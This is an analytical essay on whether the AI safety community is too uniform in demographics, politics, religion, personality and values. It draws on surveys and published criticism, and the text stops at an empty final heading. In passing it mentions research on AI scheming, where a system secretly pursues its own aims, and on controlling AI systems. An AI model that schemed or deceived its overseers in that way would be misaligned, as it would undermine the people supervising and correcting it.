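# Homogeneity in the AI safety community and its effect on views of AI risk

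## The community and the charge that it is too uniform

The artificial intelligence (AI) safety community is a loose network of people who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Many of them worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The network includes effective altruists, rationalists and alignment researchers. In surveys, all three groups are mostly male, young, secular and highly educated. Critics, including some members, argue that people so alike will overlook dangers, misjudge the ones they notice and fail to catch their own mistakes. Defenders answer that people who study the same evidence should come to agree.

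### Where the groups came from and how far they overlap

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited money and time. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, the movement began as a small community focused largely on malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation. It now directs tens of billions of dollars in grants and counts existential risk from AI among its top concerns, partly because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

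The rationalist community consists of the readers and writers of two websites, LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten (ACX), who share an interest in reasoning well and avoiding bias. LessWrong grew out of an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias. Its shared reading is a long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also wrote a Harry Potter fan fiction that has brought in more readers than anything else.

Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre for this work, in 2000. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of a machine that pursues paperclip production to the point of catastrophe, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley. But most academics regarded the subject as fringe until recently, the AI professor David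 Krueger told Transformer. Researchers instead built their own training programmes and forums, and much of their money came from donors close to effective altruism. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder.

The groups share founders, reading and money, but it is harder to say how many members they share. The *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* drew 558 responses. Of those who answered the question about effective altruism, 28.2% called themselves effective altruists, 34.7% chose "sorta" and 37.1% said no. The previous year's survey had 186 respondents, and *2022 Survey Results* reports that 47.8% had also taken that year's ACX survey.

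The share of LessWrong readers who are effective altruists does not show what share of effective altruists read LessWrong. If 300 of 1,000 LessWrong readers were effective altruists, and there were 10,000 effective altruists in all, 30% of the readers would belong to the movement but only 3% of the movement would read LessWrong. A survey of the readers could then badly misdescribe the movement. The census is also a poor stand-in for alignment researchers, because only 15.6% of respondents worked or studied in AI. Its organiser invited anyone who roughly identified with the site, including people who hardly read it. Views can also differ between the groups. The effective altruists polled for *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* seemed lukewarm about longtermism, which outsiders often take to be the movement's central belief.

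### Versions of the charge

In 2020, an effective altruist with five years' experience of the movement set out an early and unusually full version of the charge that the community is too uniform. The critic argued that people who want to do the most good per dollar prefer colleagues who share their values, because they then spend less time disputing goals and methods. Employers and funders therefore select for agreement, and the people they select choose the next recruits. Members also value intelligence so highly that anyone who questions a leader's basic assumptions risks looking slow, and they trust one another above outside experts. Eventually nobody in the group finds alternative views plausible enough to insist on examining them properly, and the group comes to hold what the critic called "mute" assumptions, which members do not recognise as assumptions.

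The critic acknowledged that the charge rested on personal experience, with some survey data on demographics and ethics, and that there was little data on whether members thought alike. The critic also granted that too much variety can make a group dysfunctional, and left open where the best balance lay.

About ten anonymous effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, pressed the case further in early 2023. They published after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed large sums to the movement, but they had written most of the text before then. They argued that "value-aligned", which had once meant "committed to doing good", now meant accepting a package of longtermism, utilitarian ethics, personal probability estimates, and a habit of treating each existential risk separately and mostly by technical means. They said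 members welcomed small corrections to this package, but challenging the package itself could cost a critic a grant. As an example, they cited an essay in a criticism contest that had warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of career damage, and the essay won nothing. That looks bad in hindsight, but judges pass over sound entries in any contest, and one case cannot show how often good warnings are ignored.

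*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) summarises a different complaint from critics in AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination by systems already in use. These critics say that a cloistered group, mainly highly educated white men from fairly affluent and secular backgrounds, presents its priorities as impartial and in the interest of all humanity. They also say its members cannot appreciate the urgency of social harms that fall mostly on other people. Bristow and colleagues describe this as one side of a stereotyped quarrel and do not endorse the stereotypes, but they think differences in background and privilege may drive some of the disagreement over priorities.

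*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how the community produces its beliefs, whereas those critics focus on who its members are. The paper covers the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It concludes that overlapping groups had merged into a single "epistemic community", a body of people with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, in which recruitment and research reinforce each other. It does not test whether the community's forecasts are accurate. In a later interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that a "pretty niche set of ideas" has captured policymakers' imaginations, and that work on building general AI, which some of its advocates expect to solve all social problems, gets far more funding than work on everyday harms.

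Transformer's version of the charge concerns social and professional ties. Funders, researchers and company staff in the San Francisco Bay Area are often friends, former colleagues or partners, and they work in a handful of buildings. According to the article, a few ideas can come to dominate research in such a setting. The article also includes arguments for a tight network. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that hiring someone he knows saves him the work of vetting a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a result, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI.

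*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures the separation between the two fields by tracing co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, selected from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties stayed within one field. Ethics researchers were nearly as insular as safety researchers, with 68.2% of their collaborations inside their own field, compared with 73.5% for safety researchers. But about half of these authors had published work that touched both fields, so the fields are less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests.

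*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro, used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers by their titles and abstracts. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Some of this gap follows from the definitions, because the coding did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people and assigned most research on social bias to ethics. Silva acknowledges the problem with how bias research was classified and offers measures that do not depend on the label, including a count of safety papers that mentioned race, which found only eight.

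Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Far more dealt with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. This fits poorly with the usual picture of a field fixated on extinction. But researchers may have chosen interpretability because they fear catastrophe, or because they find it interesting. They may also have no connection with effective altruism or LessWrong, so conference papers are weak evidence about the community described here.

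### The first reply, and four kinds of likeness

People can agree because the evidence supports their view, as chemists do about the periodic table, so agreement alone does not show that a community is too uniform. Effective altruists and alignment researchers can argue that they agree about advanced AI because they have spent longer than most people on the arguments and the arguments are good. The critic of 2020 conceded that this was one possible explanation of the movement's moral consensus. Some of the defenders whom Bristow and colleagues cite add that preventing catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe, so criticism of their wider philosophy does not weaken the case for prevention.

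The reply works better in fields like chemistry, where researchers can repeat an experiment, than it does for AI risk. Nobody can rerun the arrival of machines more capable than people, and until something like it happens, a community has few chances to find out that its shared reasoning was wrong.

It also matters what kind of likeness is in question, because the critics slide between several.

- Demographic likeness concerns traits such as sex, age, race and nationality.
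- Ideological likeness concerns politics and religion.
- Philosophical likeness concerns beliefs about minds and morals, such as consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong by their outcomes alone.
- Cognitive likeness concerns the information, methods and assumptions people use to reach a judgment.

Only similarity in how people think directly affects how well a group reasons. Other similarities matter to accuracy only to the extent that they cause or reveal similar thinking, and they may not. Two women from different continents who trained in the same laboratory may approach a problem identically, while two brothers, an economist and a virologist, may approach it differently. The 2020 critic treated demographic uniformity as only "probably indicative" of uniform thinking, but much of the published argument is less careful.

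AI research as a whole is demographically narrow, including outside the circle of people who fear extinction. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes the field as dominated by White and Asian, English-speaking men, and reports the argument that it is poised to neglect problems in India and other non-Western places. Because the whole field shares this narrowness, it cannot by itself explain any unusual views the safety community holds.

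### Three possible effects

Homogeneity could affect which risks get attention. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) argues that alignment researchers have "substantially underinvested" in problems of collective action, such as how to stop some countries or companies from benefiting from safety measures while leaving the burden to others. A community of mathematicians and programmers might well find such problems less inviting than technical ones. What counts as AI safety is also disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) starts from the idea that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI counts, and argues that researchers and organisations in the field often talk in ways that conflict with it.

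Homogeneity could also affect how probable a danger seems. Safety researchers generally expect that AI systems beyond human control will eventually be possible, while their critics in AI ethics consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues identify this as one of the root disagreements between the two camps. Transformer quotes researchers who compare present work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape-language research of fifty years ago. Scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into their signs, and a close-knit group that expects rogue AI may make the same mistake with a model's outputs. A group of confident technologists might instead underrate a danger because its members all trust in technical solutions.

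Finally, similarity among researchers could affect whether anyone corrects the group's mistakes. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person is very weak evidence, and Navaie estimates that the true share of papers citing such a check could plausibly be as high as 27.8%. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations openly. Weak checking also has causes other than similarity, such as haste and the tedious, unpaid work of peer review.

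A community can have one of these faults without the others. Its members might neglect racial discrimination and still estimate the chance of extinction correctly. Or they might attend to the right dangers but misjudge the probabilities, then correct them within a year because they argue in public and change their minds. Evidence that the community neglects some dangers is therefore not evidence that it exaggerates others, although critics often present it that way.

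### Correlation, selection and influence

If young secular men worry more about AI than other people do, that alone does not show that they worry too much. They might know more about the subject, since programmers, who are mostly men, see progress in AI at first hand. They might be biased, or other people might be biased and worry too little. The correlation would be the same in each case. It would count against their view only with further evidence, such as a finding that these traits still predict the belief among people with equal knowledge, or that people with these traits do worse on similar questions whose answers are now known. But if the traits have no evident bearing on the truth, the correlation does give believers a reason to check their reasoning.

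Members of the community may hold similar views either because people who already held those views were the ones who joined, stayed or answered the survey (selection), or because membership changed their minds (influence). Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who looks for like-minded people, joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and ends up with a career in AI risk. The story involves both processes, and a survey taken at the end of it could not separate them.

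Examples of selection are easy to find. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with people in the field who all already accepted, to some degree, that AI posed an existential risk, so their agreement on that point is not a finding. Departures have the same effect. A reader of the *FTX community response survey results* pointed out that people who had left effective altruism over the scandal might not have answered a survey about it, and a community will look more contented after its angriest members leave. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the basic worry about AI to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned of the "dominance of the machine" in 1960, decades before LessWrong existed, so some people must have already had the fear when they joined the community.

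How much weight the consensus deserves depends partly on why people agree. If a thousand people joined because they already believed something, their agreement is little evidence that it is true. It is better evidence if they joined as doubters and changed their minds because of the arguments rather than friendships, salaries or the wish to belong. To find out why people agree, a researcher would have to record their views before they joined, ask again some years later, and track down the ones who left.

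## Politics, religion, sex, age and education in the community surveys

Most information about the community's make-up comes from three recurring surveys. A research organisation runs the EA Survey of effective altruists, and a volunteer runs the LessWrong census. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, surveys his readers and published the most recent figures in *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025). The surveys can be used to check the usual description of the community as young, male, secular, left-leaning or libertarian, and highly educated. However, they mainly reach people who already belong, so they rarely help to show whether members held their views before joining or adopted them afterwards.

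| | EA Survey | LessWrong census | LessWrong census | ACX survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2024 | December 2023 | December 2024 | early 2025 |
| Respondents | 2,078 | 558 | 279 | 5,975 |
| Sex or gender | 68.8% men | 89.3% male at birth | 91.6% male at birth | 87.8% male |
| White | 75% | 78.9% (non-Hispanic) | 77.9% (non-Hispanic) | 86.8% (non-Hispanic) |
| Median age | 31 | 29 | 31 | about 40 (ages rounded to the decade) |
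| Politics | 70% left-leaning, 7.3% libertarian, 4.5% right-leaning | 32.3% liberal, 25.2% libertarian, 2.0% conservative | 36.4% liberal, 27.5% libertarian, 5.0% conservative | 65% Democratic, 10% Republican |
| Religion | no question in 2024; 86% non-religious in 2019 | 67.1% "atheist and not spiritual" | 64.4% "atheist and not spiritual" | 77% atheist or agnostic |
| Education | about 30% of those naming a university had attended one in the world's top 25 | 34.5% with a postgraduate or professional degree | 31.4% with a postgraduate or professional degree | 50.6% with a postgraduate or professional degree |

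The LessWrong census ran again from December 2025 to January 2026, but as of June 2026 the site's index of its polls, *Surveys*, listed no results from that round.

The usual description is broadly right, but it fits some groups better than others. Women make up 26.3% of EA Survey respondents, while only 10.7% of the 2023 LessWrong respondents gave their sex at birth as female. Part of that gap arises because the EA Survey asks about gender instead. By gender, 15.5% of the LessWrong respondents were women, more than a third of them transgender.

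Libertarians make up about a quarter of LessWrong users and a small minority of effective altruists, and conservatives are rare in both groups. A reader of the EA Survey results objected that a single left-right scale makes the movement look more uniform than it is, and the organisers agreed that more detailed questions would be useful. For example, two people who both choose "left" may disagree about whether governments should regulate AI companies at all.

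Respondents vary least in religion. In the 2023 LessWrong sample, 91% were non-religious, counting agnostics and "spiritual" atheists as well as other atheists. The EA Survey's organisers ask about religion only in some years, and they report little change between 2019 and 2022.

ACX readers are more highly educated than LessWrong readers, a quarter of whom had no qualification beyond high school in 2023. Many in that quarter were still studying, since 26% of all respondents were students.

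### Who answers, and who is missing

There is no list of all effective altruists, so nobody can draw a random sample of them. The EA Survey reaches people through links on websites and from organisations in the movement. *Demographics*, an analysis of the 2020 survey by Rethink Priorities, which runs it, traced 22.6% of respondents to 80,000 Hours, a career advice group. Career advice appeals mostly to people early in their careers, so this channel may make the movement look younger than it is. Rethink Priorities also estimated how much the results could change if the survey had over- or under-sampled each source, but judged the resulting ranges too wide.

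The organisers suspect that less committed members are less likely to respond. If they are right, correcting for this would change some of the 2024 figures a great deal. Among highly engaged respondents, 42.4% gave full-time work on an important cause as their main way of doing good, compared with 11.7% of less engaged ones. The overall figure was 28.7%, which implies that about 55% of the sample was highly engaged. If only 20% of the movement is that committed, the figure for the whole movement is about 18%. The figures for age, sex and politics might change much less, depending on how much committed and casual members differ on them.

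About three-quarters of the 2023 LessWrong respondents found the census on LessWrong, and another 17% found it through the chat service Discord. The organiser also asked podcasts to mention it, and announcements on two of them brought in about as many people as a banner on LessWrong's front page. A different choice of podcasts might therefore have produced a noticeably different sample.

The people who answer are also unusually devoted to the site. In 2024, 27% said one of their posts had reached the front page, a figure the organiser thought was clearly too high for the readership as a whole, and 41% had read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's long series of essays. In *2022 Survey Results*, a quarter of respondents had taken an earlier census, but by 2024 the share was more than half. The later samples may therefore represent regulars better than the many people who read a few posts and leave.

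Alexander's survey is much the largest of the three, and he emails it to every subscriber, so it depends less on who happens to visit a website in December. But people can subscribe to a blog for its articles on medicine or architecture and have no interest in AI. The blog's comment section is also a poor guide to its readers' views. Alexander had the impression that commenters wanted ever harsher punishment for criminals, yet 86% of Astral Codex Ten respondents opposed any jail time for a first shoplifting offence. Critics could similarly misjudge the wider community if they rely on its most argumentative members.

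Many people answer more than one of the three surveys, so the results don't independently confirm one another. They are also indirect evidence about the AI safety community, since only 24% of respondents to the 2024 census considered themselves members of the AI alignment community and another 29% chose "sorta". AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports a separate 2024 survey of alignment researchers, but it had only about 125 respondents. Engineers who work on safety at large companies and ignore the community's websites are probably missing from all of these samples, as are most people who have left the community.

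### The public as a baseline, and a fairer one

In November 2025 the organiser of the LessWrong census compared ACX readers with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, which samples American adults. The readers were 87.8% male, compared with 44.6% of the American sample. Half of the readers held a postgraduate or professional degree, compared with 14.3% of the American sample, and 77% had no religion, compared with 27%. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than six to one among the readers, while the two parties were about even in the American sample. The share who were married was similar in both groups, at 44% of the readers and 41% of the American sample.

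The organiser warned that AI tools had written much of the analysis under a novice's supervision, and several of the comparisons are unsound. Alexander had rounded ages to the nearest decade before releasing the data, which probably explains why the median reader appears to be 40 when the mean is 37.6. Only one of the two surveys excludes Hispanic people from "White". To compare political views, the organiser converted a ten-point scale to a seven-point one by ranking the readers against each other. This puts the middle reader near the centre of the American scale whatever their politics, so the comparison cannot show whether readers lean left. The American sample was 55.4% female, which suggests that nobody had adjusted it to match the population.

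These errors are too small to account for the gaps in sex, religion and education. But the general public is a poor standard of comparison for a community full of programmers. White and Asian men also dominate AI research as a whole, and compared with that field, the shortage of women is less remarkable and the shortage of Asian members more so. Only 10.3% of the effective altruists and 9% of the 2023 LessWrong respondents identified as Asian.

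A rough calculation shows how much of LessWrong's maleness its members' occupations could explain. In 2023 about 71% of respondents worked or studied in computing, engineering, mathematics or physics. Suppose that women make up a fifth of the people in those fields and half of the people in every other field. A group with the same mix of occupations would then be about 29% female:

0.71 × 20% + 0.29 × 50% ≈ 29%

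The actual share of women was 10.7% by sex at birth, or 15.5% by gender. The assumed proportions are only illustrative, but occupation could explain the whole shortage only if they were far too high. Even with no women in the technical fields, the expected share would be about 15%. Something else about the site, or how people find it, must also favour men.

Academics are also a poor comparison group for LessWrong, but for a different reason. Only 10% of the 2023 respondents had a doctorate, and about 4% held teaching posts. Many respondents resemble working programmers more than professors, so comparing them with university staff would exaggerate how young the community is and how few credentials it has.

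Most members rejected their family's religion at some point, so upbringing does not explain their lack of religion. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 60% of respondents described the family they grew up in as theist, either "lukewarm" or "committed", and only 17% as atheist and not spiritual. Among ACX readers, 66% came from Protestant or Catholic families, fairly close to the 79% of Americans in the General Social Survey. It is unclear from the published figures whether members rejected religion before or after finding the community, so selection and influence are both possible.

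### Changes since 2014

Effective altruists have grown older. The mean age in the EA Survey rose from 27.4 in 2014 to 32.4 in 2024, and the median from 25 to 31. If nobody had joined or left, the mean would have risen by ten years, so newcomers have held it down. But people in recent cohorts first got involved at about 28 on average, compared with about 25 in the earliest cohorts. Undergraduates fell from 17.7% of respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024.

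The share of men fell from 75.9% in 2014 to 67.9% in 2018 and has stayed between 66% and 71% since. Women make up a larger share of recent joiners than of people who joined long ago, which could mean that recruitment has improved or that women leave sooner. If every year's intake were 35% women but women left twice as fast as men, the older cohorts would have a higher share of men and the overall share of women would not rise. The survey organisers raise both possibilities but did not settle the question in their 2024 results.

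Racial diversity has increased somewhat more clearly. The share of respondents who were white fell from 88.5% in 2017 to 75% in 2024, and it is lower in recent cohorts than in early ones.

The movement has also shifted from the left towards the centre-left. One reader of the 2024 results suspected that left-wing members had quit over the movement's scandals, and noted that the number of respondents had fallen by about 40% since 2022. The organisers tested this idea by looking for the 2022 respondents among those of 2024, which they could do because roughly nine in ten respondents had logged in or given an email address.

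Some people changed their answers between surveys. Of 228 people who called themselves left in 2022 and answered again in 2024, 154 still did and 61 had moved to the centre-left. People on the left were only slightly more likely to drop out of the sample (77%) than those on the centre-left (73%) or in the centre (74%). The rates were highest for the centre-right (85%) and the right (83%), although both groups were small. If the people who dropped out also left the movement, their departures are making it slightly more uniform politically.

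This is the closest any of the three surveys comes to separating changes in people's views from changes in who belongs to the community. But the organisers could not match around three-quarters of the 2022 respondents two years later, and they cannot tell whether those people quit, skipped the survey or used a different email address. The answers also can't distinguish the influence of other effective altruists from the effects of getting older or reacting to national politics.

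LessWrong's trends are less reliable, because the census drew 3,083 responses in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023. Its respondents seem to have aged since 2016, but that may be because the people who still answer are the ones who stayed.

Census respondents have long been asked when the singularity will occur, a hypothetical point when technological change, probably driven by AI, becomes too rapid for people to follow. In five consecutive surveys, a quarter of respondents gave a date of 2150 or later. By 2022 the median answer was earlier than the first-quartile answer in 2016, and in 2023 the median was 2040. This shift is consistent with the community revising its views in response to rapid progress in AI, but the sample shrank from 3,083 to 186 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so some of the change may come from a different set of people answering.

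### Similar people who disagree about AI

ACX readers disagree widely about the danger of AI, although they are among the most demographically uniform people in these surveys. They are mostly white, male, secular graduates, and they read the same blog, whose author often writes about AI. Of the thousands who answered in 2025, 13% were not at all worried about existential risk from AI, 22% were not very worried, 22% were neutral, 26% were somewhat worried and 17% were extremely worried.

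LessWrong respondents' estimates of catastrophic risk also vary widely. When asked in 2024 for the chance that a catastrophe of any kind would kill more than 90% of humanity by 2100, the middle half of respondents gave answers from 10% to 65%. These figures are more reliable than those from 2023, when the question's heading contradicted its text, so some people may have given the chance of survival instead.

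A young man with a computing degree and no religion will not necessarily fear AI, since ACX readers tend to share those traits and still disagree with each other. The traits could still make the fear more likely. Testing this would require asking a sample of the public the same question and comparing people who differ in sex, religion or education. The General Social Survey does not help, because its question was about AI taking over jobs. In that survey, 28% of Americans were extremely worried about this, which at first made ACX readers look calmer about AI than the public.

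The ACX question also covered one danger only, so the spread of answers does not show which other dangers readers notice or neglect.

Although this readership is divided, the AI safety workforce could still be unanimous if nearly all its recruits come from the worried 43%. The same selection could produce a unanimous workforce from a demographically mixed readership, so such unanimity is not evidence that the members' sex or religion has shaped their beliefs.

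### Appeal or recruitment

The community might be mostly male, white and secular because its ideas appeal mainly to such people, or because it has looked for members in only a few places even though its ideas appeal more widely. The *Kagan and Fitz survey* tested these explanations for effective altruism with 530 Americans recruited online. Participants read an introduction to evidence-based giving, then answered seven questions about whether they supported the movement, wanted to learn more, would donate according to its principles or would call themselves effective altruists. They also divided $100 among a deworming charity, the Make-A-Wish Foundation, a local school choir and themselves.

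Women supported the movement more than men did, even after the researchers controlled for women's greater general generosity. White people, atheists and young people were no more supportive than average, and Black or Christian participants were, if anything, more supportive. People with more empathy tended to support the movement more, as did people who prefer to find the best option rather than settle for a good one. These results suggest that the movement's make-up is not a natural consequence of its ideas.

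Participants had just read a favourable description and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and it is unclear whether the sample was representative or the $100 was real. A more basic objection is that the description may have been too agreeable. Most people will accept that a charity should help as many people as it can, but far fewer might accept that they should give to strangers abroad instead of neighbours, or weigh the interests of people who will live thousands of years from now. One critic guessed that more than half of those who endorsed the description would strongly object to several of the movement's central ideas. Participants also did not read a case for working on AI risk, so the study does not show whether that case appeals equally to men and women.

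Agreeing with an idea is also only a first step towards joining the people who promote it. A commenter on *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA* doubted that even 5% of people who complete an introductory course in effective altruism change careers because of it. The ideas could therefore appeal to many people while the few who commit to them remain unusual. Those few may have more savings, fewer people to support, or friends who have already changed careers.

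There is good evidence that recruitment has played some part. EA Survey respondents named Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard most often as their universities, and the survey's organisers attribute this at least partly to the movement's outreach there. Half of all respondents first got involved by the age of 24. Recruiting at a few famous universities will attract young people with excellent exam results, even if the movement's ideas might also have appealed to others.

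Rethink Priorities polled American adults and found that few had heard of effective altruism. Democrats and Republicans differed sharply over climate change but only a little over AI risk, so Republican indifference to AI is unlikely to explain why almost no effective altruists lean right. The movement's other causes may put Republicans off, since the parties differed more over global health and farm animals than over AI risk. Another possibility is that recruiters met few Republicans on campus.

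LessWrong has done less deliberate recruiting, but its members also come from a few main sources. In 2023, about 28% had come through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, 16% through Alexander's blogs and 11% through a friend. Nearly nine in ten of Alexander's readers are men. As long as LessWrong draws so many newcomers from his blogs, it will probably stay mostly male, regardless of what women would think of its arguments.

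## Personality and moral outlook of alignment researchers

Temperament and moral values may affect how people judge a danger more than their sex, age or religion does. The main source on these traits in alignment researchers is an early 2024 survey by AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research. The 2018 EA Survey included optional personality questions, which 1,602 people answered at least in part. It covers effective altruists in general, but its sample is much larger than AE Studio's, and its organisers took more care in comparing respondents with the public.

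### Who answered the 2024 survey

In a LessWrong post titled *Survey for alignment researchers!*, AE Studio invited "anyone who is associated with alignment" to complete a short form. It promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each respondent who was a researcher with current grant funding. About 125 people responded, and the company donated $3,720, which implies that 93 of them met this condition.

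The money may have attracted some people more than others. Of the 93, 37 chose to support AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers that had publicly said it needed funds. One respondent had heard about the survey in the camp's chat channel, filled it in largely for the $40, and doubted that they had done enough to count as an alignment researcher. Cameron Berg, the survey's lead author, replied that only seven of 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp. About 80% of all respondents were receiving funding for their work, and about three-quarters had been doing it for more than a year.

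The survey's sample probably represents newcomers better than the people who run large safety teams. Only about 40% of respondents had been in the field for two years or more, and although 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, such an organisation can be very small. A LessWrong reader suspected that busy, senior people would have ignored a long survey from a little-known company, though at least one researcher from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta answered.

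Most respondents were under 30. About 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four called themselves conservative. In a parallel survey of effective altruists, the progressive share was about 80%.

AE Studio reports that 84% of respondents were men, but also that men outnumbered women by almost 9 to 1. If everyone else were a woman, the ratio would be about 5 to 1. Both figures can be right if about 9% of respondents were women and the remaining 7% gave another answer or none. The company's figures for effective altruists, 60% men and a ratio of 2 to 1, fit the same explanation, since they imply 30% women and 10% others. The anonymised responses are public, in a code repository called *alignment survey dashboard*, so counting them would show whether this explanation is right.

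### Are they unusually anxious?

Both surveys measured the "Big Five", the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. These are openness to new ideas and experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). People rate how well short descriptions fit them, and these ratings are used to calculate a score for each trait.

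AE Studio found that alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap in neuroticism. They were about average in agreeableness. The company suggested that sensitivity to negative emotion might help draw people to AI safety. A critic could argue that the community expects catastrophe because so many of its members are anxious.

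In the 2018 EA Survey, by contrast, male effective altruists scored lower on neuroticism than other men, by about 0.39 standard deviations among those aged 21 to 30. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 65% of these men were less neurotic than the average man their age. The only other clear differences were that younger men and older women in the movement scored somewhat higher on conscientiousness than their peers.

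The two surveys probably disagree mainly because they used different comparison groups. AE Studio took its general-population figures from the paper that validated its version of the personality test. *Evaluating the complete (44-item), short (20-item) and ultra-short (10-item) versions* (Mastrascusa, Antunes and colleagues, 2023) tested 3,565 people from every state of Brazil. A gap between English-speaking AI researchers and the Brazilian public could reflect nationality, or the translation of a word like "nervous", as easily as anything about AI. One reader said the extraversion finding surprised them more than any other result, which adds to the doubt.

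The EA Survey compared its respondents with people of the same sex and age band. Women tend to report more neuroticism than men, so a mostly male group would appear less neurotic than the general public even if its members were typical of their sex. One weakness of the comparison is that the baseline came from people who had volunteered for an online study of musical tastes.

Other differences between the surveys seem less important. The samples were six years apart, but the movement's age and sex ratio had barely changed. AE Studio's sample of effective altruists, which also looked more neurotic than the public, consisted mainly of people who spent at least five hours a week on a cause. But the EA Survey's organisers found that the roughly 250 of their respondents who volunteered that much were even less neurotic than the rest.

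Effective altruists scored lower on agreeableness in a 2018 survey than in AE Studio's survey, partly because the questions differed. In 2018, many respondents described themselves as both "sympathetic, warm" and "critical, quarrelsome", and the second answer lowered their scores. AE Studio's test had no item like the second one. A readiness to quarrel could help a community that otherwise thinks alike notice its mistakes.

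The better comparison therefore doesn't support the idea that anxious temperaments produce the community's fears. It doesn't rule the idea out for alignment researchers, because nobody has compared them with people of the same age, sex and country. Anxious people might also avoid this work. A reader of the 2018 results pointed out that jobs in effective altruism often depend on short grants, and that the movement expects its members to tolerate a high chance of failure.

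### Enjoyment of thinking

Effective altruists differ more clearly from the public in their need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking. The 2018 survey measured it by having respondents rate four statements from 1 to 5, including one about finding abstract thought appealing. The average score was 4.35, and the most common answer to every statement was 5. Samples of the American and British public scored lower. Men tend to score higher than women, which explains some of the gap, but the organisers doubted that demographic differences explained all of it.

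People in a movement that admires intelligence may exaggerate how much they enjoy difficult problems, which could explain some of the gap. Even so, the gap is closer to evidence of similar thinking than anything in the demographic surveys. A shared taste for abstract argument might affect which risks get attention. The case for existential risk from AI has long rested on reasoning about machines that did not yet exist, and people who enjoy such reasoning will read more of it and perhaps find it more persuasive. People who prefer concrete cases might start with harm that has already happened, such as a faulty welfare algorithm cutting off someone's benefits.

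This enjoyment of thinking might also make the community more accurate, if people who have it check their arguments more carefully. The four statements measure how much people like to think, but not how well they think or whether they share the same assumptions, so two people with perfect scores could still disagree about everything.

In the 2018 results, members of the effective altruism movement scored 3.47 on a measure of the tendency to look for the best option rather than a good one, about the same as the 3.52 that another study found among 335 American adults. The Kagan and Fitz survey, however, found that people with this tendency were more likely to support effective altruism. A trait can make people more likely to approve of a movement without being unusually common among its members.

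### Moral values

AE Studio also used a version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to considerations such as suffering, fairness and respect for authority. It grouped the answers into three scores:

- Traditionalism covers respect for authority, loyalty and social stability.
- Compassion covers care for vulnerable people and fairness.
- Liberty covers personal freedom, resistance to excessive government control and the right to personal wealth.

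Alignment researchers scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion. Their liberty scores formed a rough bell curve that leaned slightly towards liberty. In the parallel survey, effective altruists scored higher on compassion and lower on liberty than alignment researchers did, so the two groups differ in values as well as politics.

Small differences on these scales deserve little weight. Researchers have used the questionnaire in many hundreds of studies, but *Remapping the foundations of morality* reports that existing models of what its questions jointly measure fit the data poorly, and proposes a new one. The low scores on traditionalism are easier to trust because they agree with other evidence: the sample included only four conservatives, and the LessWrong census found few religious people.

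Members score high on compassion, but a person can believe that the suffering of strangers matters enormously without being unusually tender-hearted. In 2018, effective altruists scored somewhat lower than American undergraduates on empathic concern, which covers being touched by events and feeling for people less fortunate than oneself. The organisers attributed this to demographic differences, especially the shortage of women.

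The near-absence of traditional values could limit which risks the community notices. Someone who cares deeply about family, loyalty and established institutions might worry first about children forming attachments to chatbots, or about machines taking over the work of priests and teachers. Neither survey tested whether people with traditional values pay attention to different dangers.

### Whether temperament predicts opinions about AI

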